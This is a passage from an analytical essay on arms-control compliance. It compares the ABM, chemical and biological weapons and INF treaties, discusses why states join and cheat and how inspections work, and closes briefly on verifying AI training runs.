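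The Soviet Union also complied with the ABM Treaty more than a pattern of cheating would suggest. It kept its one permitted site around Moscow and never deployed a nationwide defence. It dismantled the radar, although Koch and colleagues think it might have resisted longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power. Both sides stretched ambiguous terms, which is different from breaking clear ones. The Soviet government complained, for instance, about new American early-warning radars in Greenland and England. The sceptics have a stronger case on verification. Satellites revealed the radar, but removing it took years of pressure and a change of leadership.

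### How the United States left

The United States first tried to loosen the ABM Treaty by reinterpreting it. In the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based defences under its Strategic Defense Initiative, and its lawyers argued that the treaty permitted testing systems that used new technologies. This contradicted Nixon's August 1971 instructions to the delegation to seek a ban on developing or testing any space-based system. The new technology was not ready for such tests, and the Clinton administration restored the traditional interpretation.

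Clinton then tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence, and Russia refused. By 2001 the technology had improved, and American officials were more worried about small missile forces in countries such as North Korea. The Bush administration openly acknowledged that its plans conflicted with the treaty. In November, Burr reported that the administration had postponed tests that might have broken the rules, because it needed Russian cooperation after the September 11 attacks. The United States gave notice in December and left the treaty in June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not claim to feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

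Maurer considers this the natural result of the 1972 compromise, because the officials who wanted an advantage had always seen the treaty as temporary. Their successors withdrew from it once American technology seemed ready.

### What the private motives predicted

An analyst who read Kissinger's briefing notes in 1972 could have correctly forecast that the United States would leave the treaty openly if it stopped serving American interests. Before exceeding the SALT II limits, Reagan likewise announced that he would abandon them. The theory predicts that a party that wants to constrain its rival will withdraw when inspection is strong and the rival's restraint has lost value, and this describes American conduct fairly well in both cases.

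The same analyst would have been badly wrong about the timing. In its warning, the delegation gave the Soviet Union five years to agree to fuller limits on offensive weapons. Laird had wanted such an agreement by the mid-1970s, or else new defences for the Minuteman missiles. The five years ended in 1977 without an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty. That autumn it agreed with the Soviet Union that the treaty was working well and needed no amendment. By then Congress had ended operations at the only American ABM site. Laird and Packard had left office, and the government no longer acted on the condition they had set.

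The motives also don't clearly explain why the United States withdrew instead of cheating. Congress votes on the defence budget in public, and officials leaked details of Safeguard throughout the negotiations, so no administration could have built a nationwide missile defence in secret, whatever its reasons for joining. The Soviet Union was much more secretive, although that can't fully explain the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was too large to hide.

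Domestic politics explains much of the bargaining. Kissinger conceded in his briefing notes that Congress would not have paid for the full Safeguard system "under any circumstances", so the treaty took away little that the United States could have built at the time. His staff had estimated in January 1971 that, against the worst Soviet threat projected for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence. Because the treaty constrained the United States little, American compliance in the 1970s reveals little about motive.

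The White House also had its reputation to consider, and a leader who wants credit for an agreement may be less careful about its terms. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes pressure for a settlement at a time of growing opposition to the Vietnam War. When the official negotiators seemed about to reach a deal before Kissinger did, he warned the Soviet ambassador that Nixon would take it as a personal affront. Kissinger had casually agreed in his own secret talks with the ambassador to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, and later had to bargain to get them included.

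The Soviet Union was close to parity with the United States in 1972 and expanding its forces, while Russia in 2001 was much weaker. That change could explain the withdrawal regardless of what officials wanted in 1972. But the balance of power changed little between Clinton's last year in office and Bush's first. Clinton accepted Russia's refusal to amend the treaty and stayed in it, whereas Bush gave notice of withdrawal within a year of taking office. This suggests that the aims of the people in charge affected the decision, though the comparison covers only two presidents, and Clinton had less time left to act.

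## Chemical weapons treaties: a comparison of members by why they joined

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has more than 190 parties, whereas SALT had only two. Eight of the convention's members have declared stocks of chemical weapons. Those eight accepted the same text and inspectors for different reasons, so we can compare how they behaved after joining. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is also useful because many governments, when they joined, stated the conditions under which they would no longer be bound by it.

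### The right to retaliate

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but lets members make and store them. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes it as a contract, because its members agreed to be bound "as between themselves". If one side in a war uses gas, a member on the other side may use it in return. The ban also doesn't cover use against non-member states, colonies or rebel groups.

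Many governments made this explicit by adding a reservation, a statement limiting what a state accepts when it joins. The usual reservation bound the state only towards other members and released it from the ban if an enemy or the enemy's allies used gas. The Otago Daily Times' *Chemical Warfare* (1929) reported Britain's reservation and similar ones for Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and the Irish Free State. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the reservations generally reduced the Protocol to a ban on first use among its members.

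A reservation is unusually good evidence of motive because a government put it into law before any war tested it. Like an adjustment clause, it shows that the government's restraint depended on its enemy's. But that fits the stability motive and the rival-constraint motive equally well.

Reputation mattered too. In 1920 Britain asked a commission of military officers at the League of Nations about poison gas. Zanders reports that the officers thought gas cruel, though no more so than some other weapons, and doubted that limits on peacetime production would restrict its use in war. France then conceded that the League's Council had to express an opinion because the press knew that gas was on the agenda, and the Council condemned the use of gas. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, treats the involvement of defence officials as a sign that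 arms control is substantive rather than meant to score points or cast blame. The Council's condemnation had little support from defence officials.

The reservations predicted conduct poorly. Italy ratified the Protocol without one and used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Iraq joined with the standard reservation, which allowed only retaliation, yet used gas against Iran in the 1980s. Neither Britain, which had a reservation, nor Germany, which did not, used gas against the other on the battlefield in the Second World War.

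The victim's ability to retaliate explains these cases better. Ethiopia had no gas, and Iran had none when Iraq began its attacks, but Britain and Germany both had large stocks. In the compliance condition, L was high for Britain and Germany and low for Italy and Iraq.

Ireland withdrew its reservations in February 1972, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Withdrawal of reservations made upon accession by Ireland* (1972). Zanders notes that most members have now done the same to avoid contradicting two later treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under these, each state promises "never under any circumstances" to have the weapons, even if an enemy breaks the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids reservations to its articles, so evidence of its members' motives has to come from elsewhere.

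### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

The Convention came into force in April 1997. Members must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The original deadline for destruction was 2007, but members could get an extension of up to five years.

The inspectors also visit civilian factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses and the Convention leaves their commercial production legal. The difficulty of controlling such production was already familiar in 1920, when the French delegate René Viviani told the League of Nations that preventing the use of gas would mean preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns.

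A routine inspection, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, checks that a factory's declaration is correct and that the factory isn't making the most dangerous chemicals. A challenge inspection starts when another member alleges a violation, and can take inspectors to an undeclared site at short notice. The host government may limit their access to what is relevant to the allegation. General John Shalikashvili, then the highest-ranking American officer, told the Senate that these were the "most intrusive verification provisions of any arms control regime to date", though he added that no treaty is completely verifiable (Congressional Record (1996)).

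In the Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, although several publicly accused others of cheating. The inspectors therefore spent those years mostly checking what governments had chosen to declare. By 2023 members had destroyed all declared stockpiles, as the British representative Joanna Roper acknowledged in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*.

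The table compares seven of the eight states. It leaves out Iraq, which joined in 2009 and declared the remains of an earlier government's programme.

| State | Best-documented reason for joining | Declared stock (tonnes, approximate) | Declared stock destroyed | Signs of undeclared weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Eliminating Russian and other stocks | 27,800 | 2023 | None known |
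| Russia | Little documented | 40,000 | 2017 | Nerve agents used in assassination attempts |
| India | Little documented | 1,000 | 2009 | None known |
| South Korea | Little documented | Not published | 2008 | None known |
| Albania | Unrelated to its stock, which it found later | 16 | 2007 | None known |
| Libya | Ending its isolation | 25 of mustard agent, plus ingredients | 2014 for mustard agent, 2018 for the rest | Mustard-filled shells, revealed in 2011 |
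| Syria | Avoiding an American attack | 1,300 | 2016 | Bombs, rockets and chemicals, and repeated use |

### The United States and Russia

The Convention required less of the United States than the size of its stock suggests, because the country had decided to disarm long before 1997. In April of that year the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, wrote to the Senate's majority leader that "the CWC requires other nations to do what the United States is already doing". The letter appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a record of hearings on ratification. In it, the board said that Congress had voted in 1985 to end production and start destroying the existing stock. This slightly overstated the case, since the United States made a new type of chemical shell between 1987 and 1990.

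Supporters of ratification could therefore present the treaty mainly as a limit on others. The Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* (1996) argued that the United States had no other way to get Russia to eliminate its stocks, or to start inspections there when it had unresolved concerns. This is a rival-constraint motive, stated before the conduct we want to predict. Some in Washington doubted that the treaty would constrain others, and three former secretaries of defense testified against ratification when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened its final round of hearings.

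In theory, a party with this motive is tempted to cheat once its rival has disarmed. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States kept destroying its own until it finished in 2023. But the United States had wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway, so g was close to zero and its compliance is weak evidence about the effect of the motive.

Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012 by five years, and the United States missed it by eleven. Russia was short of money and relied partly on foreign funding, including American funding for a large destruction plant. In the United States, communities near the depots objected to incineration, and the army had to develop other methods. Neither country was using the delay to hide weapons, so these cases support the managerial school's view that many breaches are due to a lack of capacity.

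In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same substance. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical but did not name a culprit. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia, and several European laboratories and the OPCW found a similar agent in his samples. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings and has never declared a Novichok programme.

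If Russia was responsible, it complied with one part of the treaty at great expense while violating another. The theory of thresholds can explain this. Inspectors could easily see 40,000 tonnes of ageing weapons, so the chance of detection (p) was high. The weapons were dangerous to store and of doubtful military value, so the gain from keeping them (g) was low. An assassination needs only a tiny quantity, which a laboratory can hide. A party that cares about its reputation would be expected to behave this way, but so would a party with either of the other motives if it expected to gain from the hidden breach.

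Treating Russia as one party may also be misleading. The soldiers and engineers who destroyed the declared stock were different people from the intelligence officers whom Britain accused. In 2024 the United States also accused Russian forces of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

### India, South Korea and Albania

India promised in a 1992 declaration with Pakistan that it would never possess chemical weapons. In 1997, after joining the Convention, it disclosed a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes. Although it had broken its earlier promise, India finished destroying the stockpile in 2009, and nobody has produced evidence that it kept any back. The public record doesn't show whether India joined out of concern about Pakistan, for international approval or for some other reason.

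South Korea has never publicly acknowledged its chemical weapons stockpile, and the OPCW refers to the country in its documents only as "a State Party". South Korea destroyed the weapons by 2008, although its main rival, North Korea, had not joined the Convention and was widely believed to have a large arsenal. A wish to restrain North Korea can't explain the destruction, because the treaty didn't restrain North Korea. A wish for public approval isn't a good explanation either, since South Korea kept the destruction quiet. It may have wanted approval from other governments, which knew more than the public did, or felt secure enough under American protection to do without the weapons.

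Albania ratified the treaty in 1994 and only later discovered about 16 tonnes of chemical weapons, mostly mustard agent, in bunkers from the communist period. Its leaders did not know about the weapons when they joined, so their reasons for joining cannot have included any plan for them. They could have kept the discovery quiet, but the stock was old and useless to them, and the United States was offering to pay for its removal. Albania declared the weapons in 2003 and became the first state to finish destroying its declared stockpile.

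### Libya and the end of isolation

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya wanted relief from American sanctions and normal relations with the West. Some American officials put more weight on the invasion of Iraq earlier that year, which may have made Gaddafi fear he would be next. The two motives are hard to tell apart, because either would lead to a rapid, public change of policy.

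Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early in 2004 and destroyed more than 3,000 empty bombs within weeks. It did not start destroying its mustard agent until 2010, and it stopped in 2011 when equipment failed and civil war broke out. After Gaddafi's fall, the new authorities revealed several hundred shells filled with mustard agent that his government had never declared.

The promise of rehabilitation persuaded Libya to give up most, but not all, of its stock. Gaddafi obtained most of the diplomatic benefits soon after joining, when the inspectors had verified only what he chose to show them. After that, complete honesty would have gained him little more, and admitting to an earlier omission might have hurt him.

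### Syria before and after Assad

In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September. Fear of attack counts as an unusually large L in the compliance condition, although it is not one of the three motives. The United States made the threat over the government's use and possession of chemical weapons, and the threat would be less credible once the crisis had passed.

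Syria complied faster than the United States or Russia, judged only by what it declared. Foreign ships had taken its declared chemicals out of the country by June 2014. The inspectorate's account, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), confirms that those chemicals and all 27 production facilities Syria declared were destroyed.

But attacks continued. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The OPCW later blamed the government for other attacks, including three in March 2017. Chlorine is a particular problem for inspectors because anyone may possess it for purposes such as treating water, and it becomes a chemical weapon only when someone intends to use it as one.

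Other countries punished Syria, but not consistently. The United States struck a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and joined Britain and France in further strikes a year later, but Russia blocked an extension of the joint investigators' mandate. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights under the treaty.

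The inspectors had suspected a false declaration almost from the start. They have listed 26 issues since 2014 and had settled only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. So the inspectors could tell through verification that something was wrong, but for more than a decade they could not use it to locate the weapons.

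That changed after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Its information suggests that more than 100 locations may have been involved, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government declared. Samples from buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent in August 2025 and another in January 2026. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents.

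Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a republished United Nations report, says some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. By then, Syria's new government said it had assisted 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages. Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Syria also disclosed another production facility, two storage sites and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs.

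In November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, adds that her team had found more suspected production equipment earlier that month. The work is far from complete. The OPCW's May report described an army investigation into 75 undeclared cylinders that had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The OPCW had also suspended visits that spring because of threats in the region.

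Syria is a rare case in which the leadership changed while the treaty stayed the same. The OPCW points out that the new government has the same legal obligations as the old one. The inspectors' mandate also continued, but their access improved enormously. The aims of the people in charge therefore mattered a great deal, as they did when Bush replaced Clinton and withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty.

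The new leaders' motives are also fairly visible. Raed al-Saleh, the minister who leads Syria's delegation, previously attended the members' annual conference with the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, to speak for victims of chemical attacks. *Al-Saleh* (Attal, 2026) quotes his pledge that chemical weapons will have no place in Syria's future. Even a leader who did not sincerely oppose these weapons would have reason to cooperate, because each discovery further discredits Assad and wins the new government approval abroad. The government would therefore lose by hiding the weapons, which means g is negative.

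Other governments have rewarded Syria's cooperation before it is complete. In July 2026 the Executive Council agreed to restore Syria's rights, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 states co-sponsored (Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)). Less than two months earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had completed none of the measures the Council demanded in 2020. Libya also received its rewards early, though Syria's new leaders have given inspectors much better access than Gaddafi did.

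### Why the American chemical industry wanted inspectors

The Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that don't join. These restrictions were meant to put pressure on hostile governments, but they would have hurt American companies if the Senate had rejected the treaty. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that $600 million a year was at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. The association's president, Fred Webber, also warned of lost jobs in a letter quoted in the Federation's *Business backs the CWC*.

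Membership gave the industry market access regardless of what the treaty did about weapons, so the industry resembled Simmons's strategic ratifiers. It also had a motive to constrain rivals. The association said the treaty would raise other countries to the standard that American export controls already set. A reputational motive is harder to document. An industry whose products include the ingredients of poison gas has an obvious reason to support a ban, and the association ran Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme. But when its leaders addressed the Senate, they spoke mostly about exports, jobs and the national interest.

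Opponents inferred a less respectable motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* linked the association's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The association replied that American export law would still apply, and William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told the Senate the same thing. The lost sales the association described are a simpler explanation for its support.

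Webber said that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' worries, especially about trade secrets. The Federation's *Industry, business support CWC* recounts that the industry then helped to write the rules for inspections and records, and tested them repeatedly. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1993 that inspectors could not gather enough information to verify compliance without some risk to trade secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing.

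The expected burden was light. Reinsch estimated that about 2,000 American sites would have to file declarations. More than 90 percent of them would only have to submit a three-page form giving little more than their location and a range of output. About 40 sites would receive a routine inspection each year. Each site would be inspected once every 50 years on average if inspectors chose evenly among all 2,000, or once every five years if they concentrated on the roughly 200 that handled the most relevant chemicals.

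Critics expected much worse effects on industry. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that the rules might affect as many as 8,000 companies, most of them unaware of it, and argued that trial inspections had shown a danger to confidential information. The association represented almost 200 companies, so its support didn't prove that every affected company agreed.

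Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, three years after ratification, because Congress was slow to pass the necessary laws. Those laws let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate had already insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. These restrictions came from politicians, some of whom had opposed the treaty, so they are not evidence that the industry's support was insincere. But the industry had agreed to checks that it had helped design, with Commerce Department officials present to protect its secrets. Its agreement to those checks does not show whether it would have accepted a surprise visit to an undeclared plant.

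### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but has no inspectorate or routine inspections. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so joining required little change in its policy. The Soviet Union signed, became one of the treaty's three depositaries, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme.

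Much of the work took place in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

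Soviet motives are as uncertain here as in SALT. Former participants have said that officials assumed the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If the officials believed this, they may have thought they were keeping up with a cheating rival, though this explanation also makes their conduct look more defensible. Soviet leaders could equally have signed to win approval, or to encourage the Americans to stay disarmed.

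A comparison of the Biological Weapons Convention with the ABM Treaty is more informative. The same Soviet leadership signed both within seven weeks in the spring of 1972. It largely kept the ABM Treaty, which satellites could monitor, apart from building the Krasnoyarsk radar, but massively violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could check. This suggests that verification mattered more than the Soviet Union's general attitude to treaties. However, the incentives also differed. Missile defences were expensive, and American ones might have been better, whereas a secret biological programme was cheaper and gave the Soviet Union a weapon that its rival had abandoned.

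Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. The rejection was an early sign of the decline in independent verification since the 1990s.

### Motive, pressure or verification

Of the seven states in the table, there is good evidence that Libya and Syria cheated by hiding weapons, and strong evidence that Russia cheated too. Libya and Syria are also the two that joined mainly under outside pressure. A forecaster who expected only those two to cheat would have been right about six of the seven states and wrong about Russia. Pressure did remove most of Libya's arsenal and much of Syria's. But a government that joins to escape punishment wants other states to believe it has disarmed, and may not want to disarm.

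Type of government predicts compliance about as well as motive does. Koch and colleagues expect authoritarian states to cheat more often, and Libya under Gaddafi and Syria under Assad fit that description. Russia fit it by 2018, but it had competitive elections when it joined in 1997, so an analyst then might have grouped it with the democracies. Because Libya and Syria were both authoritarian and under pressure, the comparison can't show whether the type of government or the pressure mattered.

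The three motives are much less useful for testing whether motives predict compliance. Only the American motive has much documentation from before ratification, and American compliance was easy. There is almost no such documentation for India and South Korea, and an analyst who inferred their motives from their later good conduct would be reasoning in a circle.

All members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted the same verification rules, so verification can't explain why some cheated and others did not, but it does help explain what they cheated on. Every state destroyed what it had declared, where inspectors could watch, and the violations involved hidden weapons, small quantities of poison, or chlorine. None of the three suspected cheats withdrew when it broke the rules, as the theory predicts for a party that thinks its breach is unlikely to be detected or punished severely.

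Seven cases are too few to settle whether motives predict compliance. If an irrelevant trait divided the seven states into groups of three and four, the chance that the smaller group would be exactly the three suspected cheats is 1 in 35. An analyst who tried ten unrelated traits of this kind would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one perfect match.

The entries marked "none known" are also less certain than they look. Libya's shells and most of Syria's hidden weapons were found only because the government fell and its successor opened the sites. No government has fallen in this way in India, South Korea, Albania or the United States since they joined, so nobody has searched those countries in the same way.

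## Which inspections parties accept

A party's response to a demand for inspection is not a good test of its motives. An honest government may refuse in order to protect its secrets, and a dishonest one may accept inspectors it expects to fool, as Assad's Syria did.

### Transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model why a state might refuse inspection even if it intends to comply. In their model, one state could build weapons and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. To satisfy both, inspection must be likely enough to expose cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal (the security requirement).

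The transparency requirement resembles the compliance condition, p × L > g. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors notice an unfinished programme. S is the benefit of the deal, G is what the weapon would be worth, and k is the cost of the programme. The bracket is the total chance of losing the deal, because the other state finds out when the weapon is finished or when inspectors discover the programme.

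Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 70 and k is 1. The right side is then 6, so τ must be at least 0.56. If the state can safely allow only enough access for τ to reach 0.4, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. If a new instrument raises the safe limit to 0.7, any τ between 0.56 and 0.7 will satisfy both.

In the model, a deal is always possible if inspection reveals nothing of military value, because the first state can allow enough inspection that cheating would almost certainly fail. Some deals need no inspectors. The interwar navies could limit battleships because the ships were large and took years to build, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction.

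Honest parties may resist inspections because they have other secrets to protect. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence of banned weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff might have learned how to reach him. Recordings show that he and senior officials discussed this kind of danger.

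Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces between the world wars because it wanted to hide its weakness, which is almost the opposite of the reason observers usually suspect. Its navy warned that inspectors would discover how low stocks of war material were, which the minister in charge called "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and its leaders feared that France would stop believing the promise if the shortages were revealed.

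Iraq's refusal of inspections misled observers about its weapons, but less so about its long-term aims, because it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence that a party plans to cheat when fewer honest parties would refuse it. Suppose 30 percent of parties plan to cheat, and 90 percent of those would refuse an inspection. If 60 percent of honest parties would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability that a party plans to cheat only from 30 to 39 percent. If just 10 percent of honest parties would refuse, the probability rises to 79 percent. In the first case, acceptance is more informative than refusal, since it lowers the probability from 30 to about 10 percent. But this assumes that few parties planning to cheat would accept, which is true only if the inspection is hard to fool.

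### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night, so the two governments needed inspectors. In the first round of talks (1980 to 1983), the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time, and the Soviet Union refused.

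In March 1987 the United States presented another sweeping inspection plan, with no right to refuse a visit. An American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* that the Soviet Union could in principle ask to inspect CIA headquarters, but the United States would then ask to see the KGB's. The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks, says the Americans were surprised when the Soviet Union accepted the idea. In April the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Secretary of State George Shultz more thorough verification than the United States was prepared for.

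American officials now had to take seriously the possibility that Soviet inspectors would enter American factories. In August they cut their demands sharply and dropped a plan to station inspectors at missile plants. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, said the Soviet Union must not use verification to acquire unrelated American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. A State Department spokeswoman said the demands changed because Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate all the missiles instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads, and a total ban is easier to police.

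The second reason would have justified fewer inspections even if nobody had worried about spies. But Coe and Vaynman found that American policymakers had concluded they could not accept their own "anytime, anywhere" proposal, and that the CIA had even recommended no inspections. As in SALT, the Americans had demanded inspections they did not necessarily want, perhaps because they expected Moscow to refuse.

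In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman describes a meeting of President Reagan's advisers in a Miami hotel on 10 September. Verification topped the list of unresolved issues, and the advisers still disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate.

The final treaty let inspectors count the missiles, watch their destruction and visit former missile sites at short notice. They could also monitor a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was an SS-20 without revealing the SS-25's design. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*,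 an American official conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden on Soviet territory.

Soviet motives are better documented for this treaty than for SALT. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying these missiles to other disputes. He argued, among other things, that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe, and that a major initiative would counteract this. The Politburo agreed the next day. This reputation motive was therefore recorded before the Soviet Union accepted inspectors. The Soviet military also supported the treaty because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets so quickly, which suggests a stability motive.

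Neither motive fully explains why the Soviet Union became willing to accept inspection. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records showing that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about the risk. The leaders decided that the military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

Reputation may also have shaped American demands. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Reagan had spent years calling earlier treaties unverifiable, so his own needed inspections to look better than they did.

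Vaynman argues that states accept strict inspection when they are unsure whether their rival has strong incentives to cheat. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival has such incentives will sign nothing, and one that is 90 percent sure its rival lacks them can manage with an informal understanding. A hostile state that moves towards 50 percent, perhaps because its rival has a new leader, may risk an agreement with extensive monitoring. If she is right, a treaty's inspection terms are better evidence of each party's doubts about the other than of its own reasons for joining.

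### The rise and decline of inspection

Researchers can look for wider patterns in a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. It covers agreements since 1817, and its second version came out in June 2025, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 people to spend two days analysing the database for lessons about AI.

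In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

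"Independent" is a loose description. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 of the agreements. The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties. Wan and colleagues also list SALT among the agreements with inspection, although it relied on satellites. The decline in new agreements is still striking, but older inspectorates, such as the one for chemical weapons, kept working.

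Wan and colleagues think verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable. Vaynman argues that verification can arise from doubt, without trust. The end of the Cold War fits both explanations, because relations improved while nobody knew how long the new Russian leadership would last or what it would do, so counting treaties by decade can't show which explanation is right.

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensively they verify compliance. The exact scores depend on the team's choice of weights. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. The first START treaty scored 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Treaties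 on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. The team attributes the exceptions to politics, and notes that Washington and Moscow could each demand from the other whatever they had to accept themselves.

Strict inspection doesn't seem to stop states that have signed a treaty from ratifying it. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, signatories ratified treaties with more mechanisms slightly more often. But before anyone signed, negotiators may have removed any inspections that would have driven states away. The database contains only finished agreements, so it leaves out the refusals, which would be the most useful evidence, and none of these analyses measures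 why a state joined. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that companies facing strict rules, unlike armies, can move to another country.

### How inspectors could check AI

Training a frontier AI model may require a run in which thousands of specialised chips work together for months. The data centres that house these chips are large and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. But the same chips can serve commercial products, military programmes and intelligence agencies. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor who checked the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

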